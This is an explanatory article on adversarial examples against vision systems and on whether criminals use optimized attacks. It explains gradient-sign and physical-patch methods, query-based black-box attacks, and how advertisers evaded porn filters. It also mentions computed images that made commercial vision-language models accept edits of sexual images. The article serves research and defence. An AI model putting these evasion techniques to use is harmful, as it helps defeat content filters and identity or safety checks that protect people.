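# Malicious use of adversarial examples against deployed machine perception: the evidence

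## What an optimized adversarial input is, and what would count as a confirmed attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The input can be an email, a sound recording or a computer program. In machine perception it is an image or another sensor reading, such as a scan from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A person looking at a typical adversarial image still sees a turtle or a stop sign, but the model classifies it as a rifle or a speed limit sign.

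The idea of an optimized adversarial input is older than modern computer vision. By 2004 researchers had built such inputs against the simple statistical filters that catch spam, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute them against neural networks, the models behind most present-day image recognition. Hundreds of laboratory attacks followed. Meanwhile, image recognition came into use in bank log-ins, toll cameras, cars and military drones, where a misreading could bring an attacker money or kill someone. Informed people disagree about whether criminals or armed forces have used computed patterns against such systems, partly because they count different things.

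### From pixels to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record how bright each pixel is (three numbers per pixel in a colour image). A vision model multiplies and adds these numbers, usually in many layers, using values called weights that were fixed during training. This produces a score for each thing the model can report, such as "person" or "stop sign", and the software reports whatever scores high enough. Because the model receives the scene only as pixel values, anyone who can change those values in the right way can change the report.

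As an example, a toy person detector has a single layer and takes four pixels as input, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 2 (white). It multiplies the pixels by weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.4 respectively, adds the results, and reports a person if the total is above zero. An even grey image, with every pixel at 1, scores 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the detector reports a person.

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by 0.4 in either direction. To lower the score, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. The image becomes 0.6, 1.4, 0.6, 1.4, and the new score is 0.30 − 0.42 + 0.48 − 0.56 = −0.20. This is a drop of 0.8, which is 0.4 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it is enough to remove the detection.

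Someone who makes changes of the same size without knowing the weights has to guess whether to raise or lower each pixel. Four pixels that can each go up or down give 16 patterns, and only one of them flips the result. The next most effective pattern differs from it only in the second pixel, which has the smallest weight. It lowers the score by 0.56, to 0.04, so the model still reports a person. The average change across all 16 patterns is zero, because each pattern that lowers the score has an opposite that raises it by the same amount.

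The gap between the effects of computed and random changes grows with the number of pixels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if an attacker changes each of *n* pixels by ε, matching the direction of each change to the sign of that pixel's weight, the score shifts by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of *n*. If the weights are all about equally large, the computed pattern has roughly 2 times the effect of a typical random one for four pixels, and 1,000 times for a million. This is why an attack can work even when the change to each pixel is too small for a person to notice.

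Goodfellow and colleagues tested computed alterations on a one-layer model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on altered ones, with each pixel moved by a quarter of the brightness range. Adding random noise to the training digits barely helped. Neural networks trained this way misread 86.2% or 90.4% of the computed examples, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without it. So a camera system that copes well with dirt, rain and grain may have no particular resistance to a computed pattern.

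A real network has no single list of weights to read off. The attacker uses the gradient instead: the numbers that say how the model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues is the four-pixel trick with the gradient in place of the weights,

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where η is the change to the image, *x* is the image, *y* is the correct answer, θ stands for the model's weights, and *J* is the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. The symbol ∇ₓ means "the gradient with respect to the image".

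The toy model is a simplification. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along the direction of attack and found them markedly less like a weighted sum there than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear account. The reason deep networks are so vulnerable is therefore less settled than the arithmetic implies. The method still works. Attackers willing to spend more time take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

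An *optimized adversarial input* is an adversarial example found by a search that uses a model's outputs or gradients, rather than by guesswork. A sticker's strange appearance doesn't show that it was optimized, because an attacker could guess an equally strange pattern.

### Patterns that have to survive a camera

Most attackers cannot edit the pixel values in someone else's camera, but they can print something and place it in the camera's view. An adversarial patch is an optimized pattern printed or painted on or near an object. It has to work even though the angle, distance, lighting and printer's ink all alter the pattern the camera records.

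Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the disturbance inside the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the one pattern that does best on average over many viewing conditions:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the object's original colouring and *x′* the altered one. Each *t* is one combination of viewing angle, distance, lighting and error in the printed colours. *T* is the range of these combinations, with a probability for each, and *t*(*x′*) is the image the model receives under *t*. 𝔼 with *t* ~ *T* beneath it means the average over conditions drawn from *T*.

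*P*(*y*ₜ | *t*(*x′*)) is the probability that the model assigns to *y*ₜ, the wrong answer the attacker wants (the subscript *t* stands for "target", not the transformation). The model's loss measured against that wrong answer is the negative logarithm of this probability, so raising the first term lowers the average loss over all the viewpoints, distances and lighting. In the second term, *d* measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes that difference. "Arg max" means finding the *x′* that makes the whole expression as large as possible.

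A computer draws a batch of random conditions, renders the object under each, computes the gradient with respect to the colouring, adjusts the colouring slightly, and repeats the process with new conditions. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views. They then 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting colours and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The model labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another incorrect object in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball coloured to pass for an espresso was labelled an espresso in only 59.

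The wider the range of conditions an adversarial pattern must work in, the larger the change to the object has to be, so a pattern made for a street is usually visible to people. This visibility helps investigators, and a physical attack also tends to leave behind an object they can test.

### How the search gets its information

Attackers differ mainly in what they can find out about the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights, and computes gradients directly. Most of the famous demonstrations are white-box attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call full knowledge a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test systems against the worst case.

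A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has no access at all. If the outputs include a score, the attacker can use it to search for an adversarial input. With the four-pixel detector, the attacker gets a score for the grey image, then raises the first pixel by 0.1. The score rises by 0.05, so that pixel's weight is 0.5. Repeating this for the other three pixels gives all four weights. Changing a million pixels one at a time would take a million queries, so practical methods change many pixels together and estimate the gradient from the results. If the model returns a verdict without a score, an attacker can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the intended one, undoing any step that restores the right answer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

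That number, though it sounds small, applies only if the attacker sees a result for each attempt. A commercial face-matching service or a phone app returns one, but a driver passing a police number-plate camera learns nothing unless a fine later arrives in the post.

A transfer attack does not require any outputs from the target. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model that does the same task, designs the pattern on it with full white-box access, and hopes that the pattern also fools the target. It often does, because models trained for the same task tend to divide up images in similar ways, but this is not guaranteed for any given pair. Success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Transfer is likely to be the only option against a military or police system that the attacker cannot inspect or query, and the attacker may not learn whether the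 pattern works before relying on it.

### Two early demonstrations

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) answered the then-open question of whether adversarial images could still fool a classifier after being photographed. They computed altered images against Inception v3, a standard image classifier whose weights they had, and printed them beside the originals on an office printer. They then photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in normal indoor light and ran the cropped photographs through the same classifier. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images.

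When the fast gradient method changed each pixel by up to 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, the classifier got 36.4% of the altered photographs right, compared with 79.8% of the clean ones. It had scored 36.3% on the altered images before printing, so printing and photographing them barely weakened the attack. A subtler method, which took many small steps towards the least likely answer, pushed accuracy down to 1% in digital form. After printing and photographing, accuracy rose to 60%, not far below the 71.1% for clean photographs. Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to the camera wiping out the method's fine adjustments. The attack that was strongest in digital form was the weakest after printing, which is a reason for caution about inferring real-world danger from digital results.

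Their camera pointed roughly straight at the page. They also demonstrated that some of the prints fooled a different model in a phone app, but did not measure success rates.

The stop-sign experiment is better known. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed black and white stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Their search also averaged over viewing conditions, using both real photographs of signs and simulated changes. A mask kept the pattern inside patches resembling graffiti or street art, and a penalty discouraged colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To place the mask, they first let the search alter the whole sign to find the areas the classifier was most sensitive to.

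With the abstract-art stickers, the classifier read the sign as a speed limit in 100% of the laboratory images. With a second set, laid out as the words LOVE and HATE, it did so in 66.67%. The researchers then fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and sampled every tenth video frame. The classifier read the sign with the art stickers as a speed limit in 84.8% of those frames. It had read a clean sign correctly in every frame of the same drive, so the stickers caused the errors, not the conditions.

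These figures are widely repeated without the conditions behind them. Eykholt and colleagues attacked their own classifier, which distinguished 17 kinds of American sign and was right 91% of the time on its test set. The attack was white-box, and they left open whether a black-box attack would work. They also cropped each image around the sign by hand before classifying it. With roughly random crops, the attack's average success at producing the speed limit label fell to 70%, though the classifier was wrong 90% of the time.

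A car first has to find the sign in the whole scene, which requires a different kind of model, an object detector. Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested the same stickered signs on two standard detectors in 2017. Shepherd's review of the dispute, *Three Paper Thursday*, reports that the stickers never made the detectors report the wrong sign. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did defeat detectors. Shepherd also complains that Eykholt's team altered both of its training sets without explaining the specific changes. This complaint looks weaker, since the paper does describe the main ones (the team kept only the most common American signs and replaced German stop signs with American ones). The 2017 results show that stickers can defeat a known classifier on a real road, but not that those stickers would have affected any car on sale at the time.

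### Other ways to defeat machine perception

Attackers have plenty of methods that involve no search against a model, and news reports often give them the same name.

| Method | What the attacker does | Why it can work without a search |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made disguise | Alters an object by guesswork: tape on a number plate, a wig, face paint | It removes or covers what the model relies on, or makes the input *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training data |
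| Plain camouflage | Hides an object with nets, foliage or paint that matches the ground | Little of the object reaches the sensor |
| Presentation attack | Shows a biometric camera something false, such as a photograph, mask or screen | The face may match perfectly; the system fails to notice that no live person is wearing it |
| Injection attack | Feeds false video into the software in place of the camera's own images | The software trusts the video feed |
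| Deepfake | Uses AI to generate a convincing picture, voice or video of a person | It resembles the person closely enough for people and machines alike |
| Jamming | Drowns a radio signal in noise | The receiver loses the signal |
| Spoofing | Replaces a radio signal with a false one | The receiver computes correctly from false data |

Most of these labels describe how an attack reaches the system, and an optimized pattern can use several of those routes. Glasses printed with computed colours are a presentation attack that is also optimized. So is a fake face that software has repeatedly adjusted, using a face matcher's scores, until the matcher accepts it. The label alone never shows whether an input was optimized, so investigators have to find out how the attacker made it.

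Official usage is looser. Vassilev and colleagues count among real-world evasion attacks people who held up masks or other people's photographs to a face-recognition service, and a man who wore wigs. By that broad definition, adversarial attacks on deployed systems are an established fact. The dispute is about computed patterns, and includes the claim that real attackers do not bother to compute gradients.

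### Four tests for a case

A case counts as a confirmed attack only if there is confirmation that someone maliciously used an optimized input against a deployed system. The demonstrations by Kurakin and colleagues and by Eykholt and colleagues used optimized inputs, but they were not malicious and did not target deployed systems.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its *Updates* (2025) define three levels of evidence for each technique: "Feasible" for work in research settings, "Demonstrated" for an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" for use by a threat actor in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that sorts the catalogue by these levels.

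MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) rates the general technique of crafting adversarial data as "Realized" in its July 2026 data, but this doesn't show that attackers use optimized inputs in the wild. The entries beneath it for white-box optimization, black-box optimization and transfer are all rated "Demonstrated", while "Manual Modification", which means altering an input by hand through trial and error, is rated "Realized". The catalogue covers spam filters and malware detectors as well as cameras, and it can only rate reported incidents. The ratings therefore suggest that optimized attacks are missing from the record, but they don't prove that none have happened.

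Suppose a driver draws twenty stickers by hand, tests each on a number-plate app, and keeps the one that causes a misreading. This is a borderline case, but it counts as hand-made disguise because the driver used the model's outputs only to check guesses. The sticker would be optimized if a program had used the app's output for each sticker to decide how to change the next.

**Malicious** use is deliberate use to commit a crime or, by a state or armed force, to gain a hostile advantage. Suppose a woman who objects to face recognition wears an optimized scarf through a station and deliberately defeats the police cameras there. If no law forbids this, her use is not malicious, even though she defeated a real system. It would be malicious if a court had banned her from the station and she wore the scarf to get in unnoticed.

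The system must be **deployed**, meaning that it is doing its ordinary job for its real operator. Attacks on laboratory copies don't count, and neither do staged tests, even on a production car. Suppose a city tries out number-plate cameras on a public road for a month before it issues any fines, and a smuggler uses an optimized plate frame to get a van past them. This case meets the criterion because the city is running the cameras on unstaged traffic for its own purposes. It would not if the city had closed the road and invited drivers to try to fool the cameras.

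An attack counts as **confirmed** only if a court, an official finding, a recovered object or file, or independent technical analysis establishes it. This is the hardest standard to meet. MITRE notes that attackers who test their inputs on an offline copy of the model may be hard to detect, and a successful attack can look like an ordinary misreading to the operator. It is just as easy to mistake an ordinary misreading for an attack, since models misread things every day without any interference.

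A video from a war zone might show a drone flying past a truck covered in odd printed panels. The panels might have defeated the drone's software, but the drone might equally have lost its radio link, had no recognition software on board, or been after a different truck. The case stays unconfirmed until somebody examines a panel. Analysts could recover one and test it against the drone's own model. If the model missed a truck with the panel but detected the same truck behind a plain panel of the same size and colours, that would show that the pattern was responsible for the miss. Showing that the attackers had computed the pattern, rather than found it by chance, would take further evidence, such as the file it came from.

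## The case that real attackers rarely need optimized inputs

Many people who defend machine-learning systems for a living doubt that criminals run searches like these. The best-known statement of their view is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Four of its six authors worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, and the other two worked at universities. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in 2023, they said it grew out of a research seminar the summer before, where attendees from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

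Nobody on this side claims that vision models are hard to fool. Their argument is about what an attacker would choose to do, and it runs roughly like this:

1. An attacker wants an outcome, such as a stolen password or an illegal advertisement that stays online. A model's mistake is at most a means to it.
2. Several means usually lead to that outcome, and many involve no search against a model.
3. Optimization costs more than the simple means, and it requires the model itself, its outputs or a good surrogate.
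4. Attackers take the cheapest means that works well enough, so they choose optimization last.

There is good evidence that simple methods work, some of it from criminal attacks on image classifiers, but much less evidence about cost.

### A model inside a larger system

Laboratory attacks usually target one model. In their first case study, Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence that a spammer must pass to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook. The first looks for bots and scripts, and blocks the rapid, repeated queries that a black-box search depends on. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third looks for behaviour that ordinary users don't show, such as posting very fast. Only the last layer examines the content, with the kind of neural network that researchers often attack.

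A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same picture may get different responses on different tries. The kind of search that worked on the four-pixel detector therefore fails here. A single spam post also earns very little, so spammers post in bulk, and the upper layers are built to catch bulk posting. A patient spammer who imitated a normal user might get through, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect few to put in that much effort for so small a return. Their account explains why optimization would be awkward at Facebook, but it includes no count of what spammers actually tried.

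Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, based on work inside Microsoft with full access to deployed systems that had millions of users, including vision systems. Compared with adversarial examples, they judged unsophisticated attacks "currently more probable and just as hard to defend against". Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them. Even with full knowledge of the software and models, an attacker seldom succeeded on the first attempt.

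Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, also concluded in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025) that attackers don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. Both Microsoft papers are useful evidence because they report the judgement of people who broke real products. But those people were employees or invited researchers, so neither paper measures what criminals do.

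### What phishers did to an image classifier

Apruzzese and colleagues first looked for evidence about criminals in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that even catalogued "real-world" cases can include attacks that academics carried out without malice. Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a security company for the records of its phishing detector.

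A phishing page imitates a genuine website to steal passwords or other data. The company's detector judged such pages by their appearance, using several image classifiers to recognize logos, compare the page with the genuine one and find login forms. This is the closest of the three main case studies to machine perception. The phishers could not inspect the detector, and could learn its verdict only by buying the company's product and waiting for their page to appear on a blocklist.

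In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of inputs. It was uncertain about 9,174 of those imitating the 40 most targeted websites and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers independently reviewed these screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 screenshots. The other 4,500, about 45 times as many, were out of distribution for ordinary reasons, such as a company introducing a new logo.

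The 100 candidate pages used simple tricks. Phishers restyled the company's name in 25 of them, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped parts of the page in 20. Sixteen had no company name and 13 had no logo. Others stretched the logo, put patterns behind it, added duplicate forms or misspelled login words ("Passwrd"). The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so some pages combined more than one. Spammers and phishers have used many of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

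Apruzzese and colleagues found no pages that looked as if they had been made using gradients, but said they could not be certain from the pages alone. Analysts also saw only the pages that left the detector uncertain, so they would have missed any page optimized well enough for the detector to confidently classify it as harmless. A person scrolling through screenshots would probably also miss a faint computed pattern. The study is good evidence that crude tricks are common and often work, but it does little to rule out the use of more sophisticated methods.

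### Altered sexual images on Chinese social media

A larger study, *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), examined sexual images that criminal advertisers had altered to get past automated filters. They posted the images on two Chinese platforms that ban explicit content, the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. The images promoted pornography, sex apps, gambling sites and drugs, and some advertised child sexual abuse material.

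The researchers wrote programs that collected images continuously, before moderators could delete them. From March to July 2018 they gathered 3,813,888 images from Tieba's 63 most active forums. In July and August they gathered another 228,810 from comments on popular Weibo accounts. Their detection software kept images that contained text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs a contact address. It then located each person in the picture and checked that region separately for sexual content, which works because advertisers must leave enough visible to attract customers. Finally, the software ran four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and the AI company Clarifai, and kept only images that at least one of them had missed.

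That left 4,353 images, 3,395 of them from Tieba. Yuan and colleagues sorted the alterations into seven kinds:

| Alteration | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering parts, for example with stickers | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotating | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changing colours, for example to greyscale | 160 | 3.7% |
| Overlaying a texture such as brick | 132 | 3.0% |
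| Making the image semi-transparent over another | 46 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers combined methods, and 816 images had at least three. All four detectors missed the same 35.6% of the images. Individually, the detectors missed about 60% to 71%, but these rates are a poor guide to their general performance because the researchers had excluded every image that all four caught.

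To check that the alterations caused the misses, the team applied five of them at four strengths to 250 ordinary pornographic images and tested the results on the Google and Yahoo detectors. All five could weaken detection. Rotating an image by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference, but rotating it by 45 or 135 degrees made it much harder to detect. A little noise also weakened detection, and adding more had hardly any further effect.

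Random noise is much weaker than a computed change of the same size, but it works here because these advertisers had no reason to keep the change small. They could add as much noise as customers would tolerate, which was evidently a lot.

Yuan and colleagues also searched for optimized inputs by looking for images that appeared clean but got past all four detectors. They found none. To check that their software could catch such images, they computed 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model classified all 200 as harmless, while their software flagged 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably used a fixed set of tricks, without gradients.

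This is a better test than the phishing study because the researchers did not use a detector's uncertainty to choose their sample. However, they looked only for changes that a person would barely notice, so an advertiser who had optimized a strong, clearly visible noise pattern would have been counted in the table's top row with everyone else.

The case meets all four tests except optimization. It is malicious, and independent analysis confirms that advertisers altered the images and that the alterations defeat commercial detectors. The images were live on two sites that ban them, although the study doesn't establish which filters those sites ran. The platforms also matter, because strict Chinese censorship gives advertisers a strong reason to disguise their pictures. A smaller check of 80,000 images on Twitter found only six such pictures.

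### Who needs a change that nobody notices?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues complained that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, had helped invent the fast gradient sign method.

The standard research setup gives the attacker a correctly classified image and allows only slight changes to each pixel. This limit makes results easy to compare, but few criminals face it. A person looking at an advertisement or a login page has no original to compare it with. According to Evtimov and colleagues, Gilmer and colleagues found no realistic scenario that required imperceptible changes, and found that simpler attacks existed for many of the scenarios used to motivate the research.

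This undercuts a large literature on small perturbations, but it isn't an argument against optimization itself. An adversarial patch can be conspicuous and still be found by optimization. An attacker who is free to make large changes can use either a crude trick or a stronger optimized pattern, and the better choice depends on the resources each requires.

### What optimization costs

Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to put that price into their threat models, the descriptions of who might attack a system and how. They propose weighing the attacker's benefit against the attacker's cost to judge how likely an attack is, then combining likelihood with damage to get the risk, and paying for a defence only if the risk justifies it. They draw this as a set of grids. For an attacker choosing between a simple trick and an optimized input, the comparison can be written as

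$$(p_{o} - p_{s})\,V > c_{o} - c_{s}$$

where *V* is what success is worth, *p*ₒ and *p*ₛ are the chances that the optimized input and the simple trick succeed, and *c*ₒ and *c*ₛ are their costs, including the risk of getting caught. Optimization pays only if the inequality holds.

In a hypothetical case, a simple trick costs $100 and works 30% of the time, while an optimized input costs $5,000 and works 60% of the time. The attacker spends $4,900 more to gain 30 percentage points, so optimization pays only if success is worth more than about $16,300. If the simple trick works 58% of the time, that threshold rises to $245,000, which is why the success of blurred logos and noisy pictures matters so much to the argument. But if free software cuts the cost of the optimized input to $400, the threshold with the original success rates falls to $1,000. The conclusion that attackers choose optimization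 last therefore depends on actual prices, which hardly anyone has measured.

The third case study shows how hard that is. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same to a visitor but got past seven detectors. The detectors read the pages' code and returned a probability of phishing. Four teams beat all seven detectors with all ten pages, and the organizers ranked them by how few queries they had made:

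| Place | Queries | Last submission | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 42 | Two Kaspersky researchers, expert changes to the code |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 41 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 12 | One person, expert changes to the code |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 42 | Probably automated |

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting its queries. The winners used the fewest queries, but one person working alone had finished a month before them. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that expertise and working time matter more than query counts, and that real attackers rely on expertise.

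The contest also contains evidence against the premise that optimized attacks take more effort, some of which the paper discusses. The winners first planned a surrogate attack, which meant copying the detectors, but said they dropped the idea because it would have used too many queries. If queries had not counted in the ranking, they might have gone ahead. The fourth team's automated method probably took little human effort. So where attackers can easily make many queries, a search may be the easiest option. A malware contest the year before supports the premise, because its winners got all 50 malicious files past every detector with a well-known trick, hiding each file inside another program.

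Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a different version of the economic argument on Twitter in 2022. He wrote that "optimization for an adversarial ex. is not the expensive part". In his view, the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognizable mark, because his analysts would soon spot and block any attack used at scale. Berlin reaches the same conclusion as Apruzzese and colleagues but rejects part of the third premise. His reason applies best to criminals who attack in bulk, since someone who needs to get one van past one camera doesn't need a varied supply of attacks.

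Few research papers report what an attack costs in money. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested their methods on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real systems, and none of those systems was of the hidden kind that Facebook's spammers face. More than a quarter of the papers did not mention cost, and none measured human labour. Three gave a figure in money, and two of those figures were for the queries needed to attack commercial online models, which came to a few dollars.

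### From web pages to cameras

Nearly all of this evidence concerns files and web pages, where an attacker can alter every pixel for free and try again a minute later. Conditions are different for attacks on cameras, whether or not the inputs are optimized.

Optimized attacks take more effort than simple ones. Evtimov and colleagues point out that a physical patch requires knowledge of machine learning and of the target model, and that projecting a false image onto a road requires special equipment or careful set-up. In their video experiments, physical adversarial examples worked in some frames and failed in others. A system that checks whether its readings stay consistent could use those changes as a warning.

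But simple tricks also become riskier when people watch alongside the machine. A blurred logo on a web page adds no risk for the phisher, but a passing police officer may notice tape on a number plate, and staff at a border gate will certainly notice a mask. Attackers in these settings have a reason to want a pattern that passes for decoration. Success can also be worth far more. An army that might save an armoured vehicle worth millions could justify spending a great deal on a computed pattern, if it worked better than a camouflage net. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that cost matters less to an attacker backed by a state, though they note that no state has unlimited resources. Their case is therefore strongest for criminals who work in bulk and weakest for armed forces.

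### Searching without gradients

An attacker who doesn't compute gradients can still optimize an input by changing it at random, keeping whichever version lowers the model's score, and repeating. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients and models this kind of attacker, whose method differs from the gradient attack mainly in choosing candidate changes at random.

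Some of the advertisers that Yuan and colleagues studied may have come close to this. One campaign on Tieba used 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were variants of a single picture with different mixtures of noise, blur, covering and greyscale. If the advertisers noticed which variants survived and posted more of those, they were crudely optimizing against a live filter by trial and error, much like the driver with twenty hand-drawn stickers, even if they never computed a gradient. We can't tell from the images alone whether a program ever took over the design.

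### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Specialists still held in May 2026 that gradient attacks are absent from the wild. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others and does not add a new search of attack records. The ratings in MITRE's catalogue are consistent with this view.

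The third premise now holds less well for image models that anyone can use online. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes computed changes that make commercial vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, misidentify public figures. In another test, the researchers altered ten sexual images so that a model's internal summary of each resembled that of a doll or a teddy bear. Commercial image generators were then highly likely to accept requests to edit the altered images. The advertisers on Tieba had much the same problem in 2018 and solved it with noise and stickers. Now that researchers have shown that a computed solution works on commercial systems, the difficulty of the technique is a weaker explanation for its absence from documented crimes, though the success of noise and stickers is still a good one.

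## The case that such attacks already happen, recorded or unseen

Some security organizations say such attacks are already on record. In a November 2023 fact sheet for ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, MITRE (2023) wrote that "real world attacks on AI-enabled systems are happening". Its example was a loss of more than $77 million through "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system" at a foreign tax authority. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the same case under "Adversarial Example".

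Another argument is that attacks may be happening without being recorded. Criminals or armies may be using computed patterns that nobody recognizes, or their victims may recognize the patterns and keep quiet. The lack of recorded cases can't rule this out, but we can work out how many attacks could have happened without one being recorded.

### The $77 million case

In the Shanghai theft, two people used an injection attack to pass the tax office's face check. They made video from photographs and fed it in through a virtual camera. Nothing in MITRE's account suggests that they used the model's outputs or gradients to search for a pattern.

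MITRE's wording is still defensible, because its catalogue defines the technique "Evade AI Model" to include deepfakes that fool a model expecting genuine data. Whether the thieves computed a gradient matters little to a tax office that has lost $77 million, and it shouldn't matter to a bank deciding what to defend against. The fact sheet is correct by MITRE's definition and misleading only as evidence about optimized inputs.

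AVID's entry repeats the same report as MITRE's, so it does not provide independent support. Its description matches MITRE's word for word, it gives the vulnerability class as "ATLAS Case Study", and it credits the same security team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group.

### The perception cases in ATLAS

The July 2026 version of ATLAS contains 68 case studies. MITRE classes 18 as incidents and the other 50 as exercises, which are mostly demonstrations by researchers or red teams. Ten of the 68 concern machine perception, split evenly between the two classes:

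| Case | Class | What happened | Optimized input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office | Incident | Thieves injected video made from photographs | No sign of one |
| ID.me, an identity-checking company | Incident | A man used forged licences and wigs to claim benefits in other people's names | No |
| Phishing detector | Incident | Phishers altered company logos by hand | No sign of one |
| ProKYC | Incident | Criminals sold a tool that makes fake identity documents and deepfake selfie videos | No sign of one |
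| Clearview AI, a face-recognition company | Incident | Researchers found its code and data exposed online | No input involved |
| Microsoft image model | Exercise | A red team set up software to keep altering an image until the model misread it | Probably |
| Commercial face-identification service | Exercise | MITRE's red team made a physical pattern that caused chosen misidentifications | Yes |
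| Android apps | Exercise | Researchers found 54 apps whose models they could tamper with | No |
| Phone face check | Exercise | A red team injected face-swapped images | No sign of one |
| Google Photos | Exercise | Researchers extracted the app's models | No input involved |

The only computed patterns in the table come from exercises. Among the incidents, the ID.me fraudster wore the same wig in the licence photo and the selfie, so the face matcher correctly matched the two. The system's mistake was to accept a forged licence. The ProKYC entry describes how a criminal could use the tool but doesn't trace a particular fraudulent account. Security researchers got into Clearview's files, and MITRE includes the case because someone malicious could have used the exposed data to manipulate the model.

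The phishing entry describes the study by Apruzzese and colleagues under another name. It adds that the altered logos fooled the model for detecting brand imitation, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages. MITRE therefore calls the evasion "attempted".

Only three of the five incidents (Shanghai, ID.me and the phishing pages) involve an attacker who presented false or altered images to a working system. All three attackers were malicious, but none is known to have used optimization.

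MITRE's own exercise comes closest to the missing kind of case. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, describes how the team used a valid account to reach a commercial face-identification service. The team then optimized a visual pattern on a surrogate model, using the same averaging over viewing conditions that produced the 3D-printed turtle. The physical pattern made the service identify a face as someone else. MITRE dates the exercise to 2020, so a computed physical attack on a commercial face service has been possible for at least six years. The pattern was optimized, but the team staged the attack and meant no harm.

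The cases that MITRE takes from the AI Incident Database, where Apruzzese and colleagues found little in 2022, don't fill the gap. MITRE cites the database for only one of the five perception incidents, ProKYC, and in that entry's title the tool "allegedly" facilitates fraud. The database relies heavily on press reports, so it probably also misses attacks that journalists miss.

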